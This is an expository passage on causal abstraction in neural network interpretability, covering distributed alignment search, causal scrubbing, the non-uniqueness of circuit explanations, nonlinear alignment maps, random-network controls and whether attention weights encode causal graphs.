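The units of a network may not line up with the variables of the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that returns "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

H₁ := 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ := 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Output := true if H₁ + H₂ > 1.8, otherwise false

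The natural high-level model has one variable for each input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable should change the answer to "true". But if we align that variable with H₁ and swap H₁, it becomes 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the answer is still "false".

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The high-level model was right, but its first variable does not correspond to H₁.

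Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. For each pair of inputs, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and apply the same rotation to both lists of activations.
2. In the base's rotated list, replace the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable with those from the source.
3. Rotate the list back and let the later layers run.

The coordinates assigned to a variable form its subspace. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets a separate subspace at right angles to the others, and each can take its value from a different source. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses this multi-variable version to test whether differences in numbers and differences in units separately affect the models' comparisons.

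Training adjusts the rotation to minimise

sum over bases and sources of −log(probability the network gives, after the swap, to the high-level model's answer)

The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and the size of each subspace, then measures IIA with the trained rotation. Because the rotation is trained to produce the desired output, the learned subspace may overshoot or work through a dormant pathway, as in the earlier examples. It is therefore important to test the result on new inputs and compare the high-level model with others.

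### Equality and entailment

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on the same matching task. They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. These are the best IIA scores at each layer, measured on the swaps used for training:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
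| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Chance is 0.50. The network therefore computes the two comparisons by the end of layer 1, and they are no longer cleanly separable after layer 2. A search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60 for the comparisons in layer 1, so it would have missed them.

A subspace with a high score may appear to hold "the left pair matches" when it only stores the objects and later layers compare them. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation inside the subspace to find the identity of the first object. This rotation scored no better than chance, which suggests that the network had already computed the comparison.

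The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and negating both sentences reverses the implication. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether there is a negation. It reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So layer 9 still stores the two words separately. The network compares them later, which puts the arrows from the words to their relation after layer 9, not before it as the perfect score had suggested.

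Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because DAS can search over many directions in a large random layer.

### The Alpaca study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns the size of each subspace as well as the rotation. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

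They tested four high-level models. Each solves the task perfectly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish them.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

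The models that check the limits clearly did better. The models in the first two rows are compatible, because leaving the upper limit out of the second model's variables gives the first. Each figure is the highest over many positions and layers and three training runs, which somewhat favours all four models.

The best tests of these alignments used new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned a subspace for the lower-limit variable on one price range, $5.49 to $8.49, and applied it unchanged to another, $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. For the alignment of both limits, IIA was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the question, and also when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

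By contrast, a network of the same design with random weights reached an IIA of up to 0.69 in its first layer, even though it almost never answered correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.66. That alignment's IIA fell to zero in all the new conditions, so the match had arisen by chance.

Even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, IIA for the two-limit model reached 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right output. They add that a low score wouldn't prove that a causal structure is missing. The network might represent the variable nonlinearly, so that a rotation can't isolate it, or nobody may have thought of the right high-level model.

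### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares several ways of finding a known variable. Besides DAS, it tests a method that learns which units to swap, the same method applied to SAE features, and swapping the whole activation vector. Its tasks separate variables that are easy to confuse. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a part of the network might hold the position of the right answer or its letter. Suppose the base has choices A to D with the fourth correct, and the source has choices W to Z with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer X.

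These are the IIA percentages at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Variable | DAS | Chosen units | Chosen SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that constructs its features to fit the high-level model. SAE features did no better than ordinary units.

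The carry variable was the clearest failure. To compute 17 + 25, the proposed algorithm adds the units, carries a 1 and gets 42. Replacing this carry with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer to 32. The results showed only faint evidence of such a variable in Llama and were at chance for Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry at all, or may represent the carry nonlinearly.

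*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which one team tested a more flexible map by adding a nonlinear function to DAS during training. Averaged over the layers of Llama, this raised IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country, but for the carry IIA went from 54 to 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, so the gains need further controls.

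More recent work hasn't found a carry variable either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to two versions of a model on four-digit problems. After the swap, the two versions gave the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The rates were similarly low on the problems used to choose the settings, at 3.1% and 9.4%, which suggests that the method never found a working intervention, rather than finding one that failed to generalise.

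### When the method settles direction

An algorithm's arrows can be wrong even if its IIA is perfect. Let f be a true-or-false function of the input, and consider two high-level models:

Model 1: A := f(input), B := not A, output := B

Model 2: B := not f(input), A := not B, output := not A

Undisturbed, they give A, B and the output the same values on every input, but the arrow runs from A to B in Model 1 and from B to A in Model 2. On a base input where f is false, A is 0 and both B and the output are 1. Interventions then give:

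| Experiment | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1, read the output | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0, read the output | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 1, read the output | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1, read B | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0, read A | 0 | 1 |

The outputs in the first two rows agree, as they would for any other base input or value. So if we keep the same alignment for A and B, the two models always have the same IIA on single-variable interventions.

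The full definition of causal abstraction does distinguish them, because it compares all the variables, including B after an intervention on A. IIA, as Geiger and colleagues define it, compares only outputs. There are two ways to address this limitation.

One test is to set A and B at the same time. This takes two sources, one where f is true, which supplies A = 1, and one where f is false, which supplies B = 1. With a single source, A and B are always opposite, and both models return the value of B. If f is true on half of all inputs, half of randomly chosen pairs of sources will separate the models. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues used one source at a time, so their scores don't include this kind of test. A drawback is that no undisturbed run produces A = 1 and B = 1 together.

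The other way is to set A and read B from the activations, which does not require setting A and B to equal values. If B changes as Model 1 predicts, A affects B. If B stays the same while the output changes, A must affect the output by a route that doesn't go through B.

The order of the layers can rule out one of the models before any experiment. If A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 7, Model 2 is wrong, though testing Model 1 still requires setting A and reading B. If A and B are in the same layer, both models are wrong.

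These tests assume a fixed alignment. Because B is always the opposite of A, someone free to choose the alignment could call the layer 3 subspace B and the layer 7 subspace A. Model 2 would then pass every test that Model 1 passed before.

Interchange interventions can also test whether a causal model is right to leave out an arrow. In the model that adds x and y first, x affects the output only through x + y. To check this, we can run the network on (4, 2, 3) but set the part that holds x + y to its value from (1, 2, 3). The output should be 6, as it is on (1, 2, 3). A different output would mean that x also affects the output by another route.

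### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also starts with a high-level model and an assignment of network parts to its variables. But it uses swaps that should leave the network's performance unchanged. If a part holds x + y, replacing its value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (0, 3, 7) should leave the output at 6, because x + y is 3 on both inputs. If the part actually holds y + z, the swap raises the output to 1 + 10 = 11.

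According to Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing what passes along every connection in the network. If the high-level model includes the connection, the replacement comes from a random input that gives the receiving variable the same value; otherwise, it comes from any random input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

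Replacing the omitted connections makes the test sensitive to direction. Suppose A feeds into B in the network, and only B feeds into the output. Model 2 has no arrow from B to the output, so scrubbing under Model 2 replaces B's signal to the output with one from a random input, and the output is right only by chance. Scrubbing under Model 1 preserves the output. Scrubbing therefore distinguishes two models that have the same IIA on single-variable interventions, though again only for a fixed alignment.

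Scrubbing is worse at detecting parts of the proposed model that do nothing, because replacing an inert part never changes the output. An interchange intervention on that part alone would expose it, because the output would stay at 6 when the model predicts 12. Geiger and colleagues note that scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, which it uses only to select inputs. Scrubbing therefore doesn't establish that interventions on the two models match.

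### Models that hold on some inputs

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They call two inputs consistent if swaps in both directions between them give the predicted outputs for every variable. They then look for a large set of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent.

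They tried this on GPT-2 Small after training it to evaluate

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. The formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps, so the model's answers can't show which formula it uses.

Li and colleagues began with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer, o₅. Using DAS, they found a subspace in layer 7 where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78. On one set of consistent inputs, o₁ and o₂ were almost never both true, so the answer was o₃, while on most of the remaining inputs they were both true. This suggests that the subspace tracks o₃ instead of the full answer.

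A short calculation supports that reading. If the subspace holds only o₃, a swap gives the wrong output when o₃ is false for the source input and "o₁ and o₂" differs between the two inputs. Since "o₁ and o₂" is true a quarter of the time, this happens with probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19. The expected IIA is therefore 0.81, close to the measured value. Within either set of inputs, "o₁ and o₂" hardly varies, so nearly every swap works.

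The two sets correspond to two partial models. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer is o₃, and when it is true, the answer is true. Combining the two models requires a new variable, o₄ = o₁ and o₂. DAS found o₄ almost perfectly at a later token in layer 7 and less well in layer 5. Repeating the procedure on the layer 5 result identified o₁ as another variable. Li and colleagues thus recovered the steps of the first formula, starting from only the final answer.

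A high score would prove little if it were reported only for inputs selected because the causal model works on them. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which set a new input would belong to. One used the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, and another used SAE features from the layer in question. Both predicted membership for unseen inputs, and they largely agreed with each other, so the boundary between the sets generalizes beyond the inputs used to find it.

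## Whether causal abstraction picks out one causal structure

Two different algorithms can both match a network on every swap an experimenter tries. The models A → B and B → A were built as an example of this, and single-variable swaps could not distinguish them. Trained networks also have many such pairs of algorithms, and some pairs remain indistinguishable under much stronger tests.

### Ties in small networks

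A small example shows how one kind of tie arises. The inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is 1:

H₁ := max(0, a − b), H₂ := max(0, b − a)

H₃ := a + b, H₄ := max(0, a + b − 1)

Output := true if H₁ + H₂ + H₃ − 2H₄ > 0.5, otherwise false

If we delete H₃ and H₄, the remaining sum is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so the output is still right. Deleting H₁ and H₂ instead leaves the same sums. The network therefore contains two circuits (parts that can each produce the behaviour alone) that share no hidden units. The circuits suggest different algorithms. One computes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", and the other computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)".

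Both circuits run at once in the intact network, but whether an experimenter notices this depends on the direction of the patch. If we run the network on (1, 0) and patch in H₁ and H₂ from (0, 0), the output stays true, so those units appear to have no effect. Running it on (0, 0) and patching them in from (1, 0) changes the output to true, so they appear to control it completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a general rule from Heimersheim and Nanda that when either of two parallel routes is enough, restoring good activations finds both routes, while corrupting them finds only the output. The opposite holds when several steps in a row are all necessary.

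Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that fit equally well in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and had learned XOR. They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

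They then started from algorithms instead and searched for groups of units that matched an algorithm's intermediate variables. They tried two XOR algorithms on this network. Both reached an IIA of 1, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

These totals count some minor variations separately, such as two circuits that differ by one connection or the same algorithm found in two places. The more serious result is that two different algorithms both had perfect IIA.

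As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

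Larger networks can have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neurons that a typical demonstration would report in three families of pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

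### Any network and any algorithm

In those searches, each high-level variable corresponded to a group of whole units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly on all interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

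- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own unit and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows how the proof works. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). After a swap, the algorithm that adds x and y first predicts 12, while the one that adds y and z first predicts 13.

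The proof rewrites the activations in new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. One coordinate can then stand for x + y, or equally well for y + z, because both sums can be computed from the input. Swapping that coordinate gives a combination in which it identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused set of activations. We can choose activations that make the network output 12, which supports the first algorithm, or 13, which supports the second.

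Suitable activations always exist, because the inputs and swaps use only countably many, while uncountably many lead to each output. Repeating the construction layer by layer extends the match to several swaps at once. The map works as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the match.

This also undermines the two tests that distinguished A → B from B → A: setting both variables at once, and setting A and reading B. Both tests depend on a fixed alignment. If each model can have its own unrestricted map, both models pass both tests. The order of the layers only requires each map to put its model's first variable in an earlier layer than its second.

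Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps, using reversible neural networks as the maps and the matching task from the first DAS experiments. With linear maps, IIA again fell sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the earlier evidence about where the network makes its comparisons depends on the linear restriction. Nonlinear maps even reached an IIA above 80% in networks with random weights. But with nonlinear maps, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

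They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task, using an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, although those models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a large nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA both before and after that point. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

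### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that no one had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

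The drawback of a linear method is that a failed search, such as the one for a carry variable in Llama, is hard to interpret, because the network may lack the variable or may represent it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say that their comparison across training steps inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't formalize this intuition.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps raise the risk. In one of the paper's tests, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps for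 difficult tasks where simple ones fail.

One compromise is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, small nonlinear maps reached perfect IIA only later in training, while the largest worked from the start. The size of the smallest map that works may therefore indicate something about what the model has learned, but nobody has a principled rule for how small the map must be. Sutter and colleagues note that a similar debate about probes (classifiers trained to predict a variable from activations) was never settled.

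Even a strict limit on the map does not guarantee a unique algorithm. In the XOR search, two algorithms fitted perfectly although the search used whole units, which is more restrictive than allowing any rotation.

### New inputs and random networks

A lookup table should fail on inputs not in it. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this by training a nonlinear map on one set of names and testing it on a different set, which gave a low IIA. When the two sets shared names, the map generalised to new sentences, so an ordinary train-test split would not have revealed the problem. The test in the Alpaca study was more demanding because it applied an alignment to a new price range and to prompts with different wording.

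However, researchers have to choose which changes to test. If the map fails, it may be spurious, or the network may use another mechanism on the new inputs. Success doesn't rule out a rival algorithm either. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so no new inputs are left to distinguish between the algorithms.

Another check is to apply the same method to networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using a standard analysis that did not correct for testing many brain locations at once, they found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

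The paper gives a comparable example using BERT with all its weights randomized. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each review. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on reviews it had not seen. A random network can respond differently to different words, so its activations can contain information about sentiment even though the network has never learned to use that information.

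The proposed control uses random networks as the null hypothesis. The experimenter keeps the architecture, randomises the weights, repeats the entire analysis and checks whether the trained network's result stands out. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The control requires extra computation, since a simple ranking needs at least 19 random networks for the trained network's top score to be significant at the 5% level.

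*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating random networks "a very low bar". It shows that training made a difference, but two incompatible algorithms can both pass this test. The paper attributes many false discoveries to this lack of identifiability, and proposes treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty. If several explanations fit, the uncertainty should be large.

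### Keeping several explanations

A researcher might accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network does and helps control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions.

The comparison works only if the explanations make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Someone who keeps several explanations therefore needs to know which interventions they make the same predictions for.

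*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares networks without settling on an explanation of how they work. The method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures how well a linear transformation turns one variant's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, variants of the same network should be no more alike than variants of different networks. The score is 1 if variants of the same network are the more alike pair half the time, and 0 if they always are.

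In a test with known answers, 600 transformers checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They implemented six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary and John task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

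The method could let researchers study a small Pythia model and apply the conclusions to a larger one. But it needs a circuit for each network before it can make the variants, so any ambiguity about which circuit is right also affects its results. It also doesn't determine causal direction, because two networks can share an algorithm while A → B and B → A both fit each of them.

### Certifying that the remaining models agree

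Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, look for a guarantee that does not require a unique model. They first prove a limit on what anyone can learn from observation alone. Let the error of a model be the share of permitted interventions for which it predicts the wrong result. For any method that uses only observational data,

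worst-case average error ≥ ½ × largest disagreement between two models that fit the data

Suppose two models fit the data perfectly but predict different results for 40% of the interventions. The data look the same whichever model is true, so the method must give the same answer in both cases. That answer will be wrong for at least 20% of the interventions if one of the two models is true. More data of the same kind can't lower this limit if the combinations of values that would distinguish the models never occur.

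Their procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), starts with all the candidate models that fit the observations and gives each intervention a cost:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
3. Stop when no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

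If the true model is among the candidates, the procedure never discards it. So when the procedure stops, every remaining candidate agrees with the true system on all interventions within the limit, including those nobody tried. The stopping rule depends only on the remaining candidates, so an experimenter can check it without knowing the true model.

Whether ISS can distinguish the models A → B and B → A depends on which interventions and measurements are permitted. If the experimenter can set only one variable at a time and read only the output, no intervention separates them. ISS then stops immediately and keeps both models, correctly certifying that they give the same output under every permitted intervention. If the experimenter can also read B after setting A, a single intervention eliminates one of the models, provided the alignment is fixed.

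Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on networks that classify images of three coloured digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can answer correctly using either shape or colour.

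Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But on images with a single digit edited, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, the same rate as a purely colour-based rule. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this rate fell to 3% with enough data, because the training images then included the informative combinations of digit and colour.

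The main audit used 18 networks in which one unit represented each digit. The candidates differed in how that unit depended on shape and colour. An intervention could change a digit's colour, at a cost equal to the change on a scale from 0 to 1, or swap in a digit of the other size, at a cost of 1. With a limit of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, at a total cost of 4.0. Under the same stopping rule, the total cost was 33.9 when interventions were chosen at random, without checking whether they separated any candidates. The truth was among the candidates for 96% of the images, excluding three networks built to violate this assumption. Every certificate for those images held to within 0.05 in output probability.

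When none of the candidates is correct, a certificate can be void without any warning. In the three exceptional networks, the pointer's unit had no effect because the pointer's information reached the output by a separate route. Every candidate wrongly predicted that setting this unit would change which digit the network selected. ISS looks only for disagreements among candidates, so it does not seek out tests of predictions they all share. With a cost limit of 1, 97% of the runs that allowed interventions on this unit ended in a void certificate.

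Twenty additional interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of these certificates. More checks would refute more of them, but rare errors take many checks to find. A certificate that is wrong on 5% of interventions has a 36% chance of passing 20 random checks, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 60.

The audit did not require discovering the causal arrows, because they were the same in all the candidates. It also relied on having one unit per digit. In a network with distributed representations, an auditor would first have to choose an alignment map and deal with the problems that choice brings.

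### Two proposals for stating causal claims

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers reporting such results specify the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the intervention class (the set of changes that the claim covers) and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish).

A study of refusal in a chatbot can estimate how well an activation predicts refusal, or how much changing the activation changes the refusal rate. Showing that an activation predicts refusal does not establish that changing it would affect the refusal rate. Even a successful intervention shows only that this activation can change refusals on the tested prompts, and other mechanisms may also affect them. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger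 than the evidence supports. They call these mismatches "potential" because researchers may use words such as "encodes" by convention, without intending a causal claim.

They also argue that practical success is not enough, because success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. How much of the causal structure has to be unique depends on the purpose. Editing a particular piece of knowledge may require isolating each variable, while steering a model may require finding only the group of dimensions that contains a concept.

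Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Position*, want researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the results. The abstract should state whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway, which a large effect on the output can't confirm.

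Lin and Liu's audits give limited evidence about current practice. In the first, one person examined ten papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six papers discussed some of them. Lin and Liu say that they chose these papers deliberately, and that the audit can't show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether papers partly disclosed their assumptions.

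The claim that A, in layer 3, affects B, in layer 7, illustrates how each proposal would work. Following Joshi and colleagues, a researcher might define the estimand as the average change in B when A is given the value it has on another input. The intervention class would specify the inputs and the swaps. The equivalence class would include every other combination of model and alignment that predicts the same results, such as the one that exchanges the labels A and B and reverses the arrow.

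Under the other proposal, the researcher would state the assumption that the alignment map found A and B in the network and did not create them, then test it on new inputs or random networks. This is easier, but a careful list of assumptions can still leave out a rival model that fits equally well. A researcher who has to report an equivalence class is less likely to leave one out. Méloux and colleagues could list the whole class for XOR, but nobody can do that for a large network. A researcher can at least name the rivals that the experiments excluded and any known ones that remain.

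## Whether a network represents the direction of causes in the world

Patching can show that one activation affects another, but the direction of that effect may be the reverse of the causal direction in the world. In a network that infers rain from wet ground, increasing the "wet" activation raises the estimate of rain, but this is not evidence that the network represents wetness as a cause of rain.

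The experimenter has intervened on an activation, not on the ground. The later layers receive the same values as they would if the report had said "wet", so they output the probability of rain given that someone has seen wet ground. The intervention on the network therefore corresponds to an observation in the world. The same is true of a medical network that reads symptoms and names a disease. Its computation runs from effects to causes, as diagnosis requires.

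### Seen wet and made wet

Asking the network about both seeing and doing is a better test of how it handles the world's arrow. The table shows the right answers for each arrow, together with those of a network that ignores the difference between seeing and doing:

| What the network reads, and the question | Rain → wet | Wet → rain | Ignores the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone saw wet ground. Did it rain? | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
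| Someone hosed the ground. Did it rain? | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Someone saw rain. Is the ground wet? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Someone made it rain. Is the ground wet? | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

An answer of 0.69 to the hose question could mean that the network represents the causal direction backwards or that it represents no causal direction. The question about artificial rain distinguishes these two cases.

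People can make this distinction. In four experiments in *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer had participants learn about a system only by observing it. The participants' predictions then depended on whether they believed someone had observed an event or produced it.

A language model may have read that watering a lawn doesn't change the weather, so hoses and rain are a poor test. Invented variables avoid this problem, but the prompt then has to say which variable causes the other, because records of the two alone wouldn't determine the direction. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks of this kind to measure whether language models correctly update what they know about a process after an intervention. The wording also needs to vary, because Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that language models often rely on superficial heuristics when they reason about causes in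 stories. For example, a model that always took the first event mentioned as the cause would pass any test that mentioned rain before wet ground.

If a network passes, patching becomes useful again. An experimenter could patch the activations for "someone hosed it" into a run on "someone saw it". If the estimate of rain falls from 0.69 to 0.20, the network uses those activations to distinguish seeing from doing.

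### Attention weights as a causal graph

Some researchers have looked for the world's causal graph in attention weights instead. In a transformer, an attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to, known as value vectors. If A is the table of weights and V holds the value vectors, the output is

Z = AV

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, pointed out that a linear structural causal model has the same form. Let G hold the strengths of the arrows between variables and U the noise terms. Then

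X = GX + U, and so X = (I − G)⁻¹U

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects of each variable on each other variable along every directed path. So Rohekar and colleagues treat the tokens as variables, the value vectors as noise and the attention weights as total effects.

They first did this for BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, adapted the method to GPT models, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For one sequence and one head in the last attention layer, it works like this:

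1. Divide each row of A by the weight that the token gives itself. Call the result B.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = BBᵀ and turn it into correlations.
3. Test whether pairs of tokens are independent given sets of other tokens, using partial correlations.
4. Give the results to a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. It returns a graph in which some arrowheads may remain undetermined.

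Suppose three tokens have attention weights (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Dividing by the weights on the diagonal gives (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 1). The first and third tokens have covariance 0.25, but given the second token it is

0.25 − 0.5 × 0.625 / 1.25 = 0

The method therefore returns a graph with no direct link between the first and third tokens, even though a seventh of the third token's attention goes to the first. The attention weights fit the chain 1 → 2 → 3, with strength 0.5 on each arrow.

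The tests did not find the direction of that chain, because the reversed chain implies the same independence. In a GPT model, the direction comes from the rule that no token attends to later ones, which excludes any arrow from a later token to an earlier one. The tests only determine which pairs stay connected, and sometimes whether a hidden common cause could explain the connection. If there were no hidden causes, we could skip the tests and compute the arrow strengths directly as I − B⁻¹. BERT has no such ordering, so the direction must come from v-structures, and the result is an equivalence class of graphs.

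Token order is a reasonable guide to causal direction in a board game, where earlier moves affect later ones, but a bad guide in prose, where an effect can be mentioned before its cause. In "The path is slippery because it rained", a GPT model's attention could never yield an arrow from "rained" to "slippery", because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

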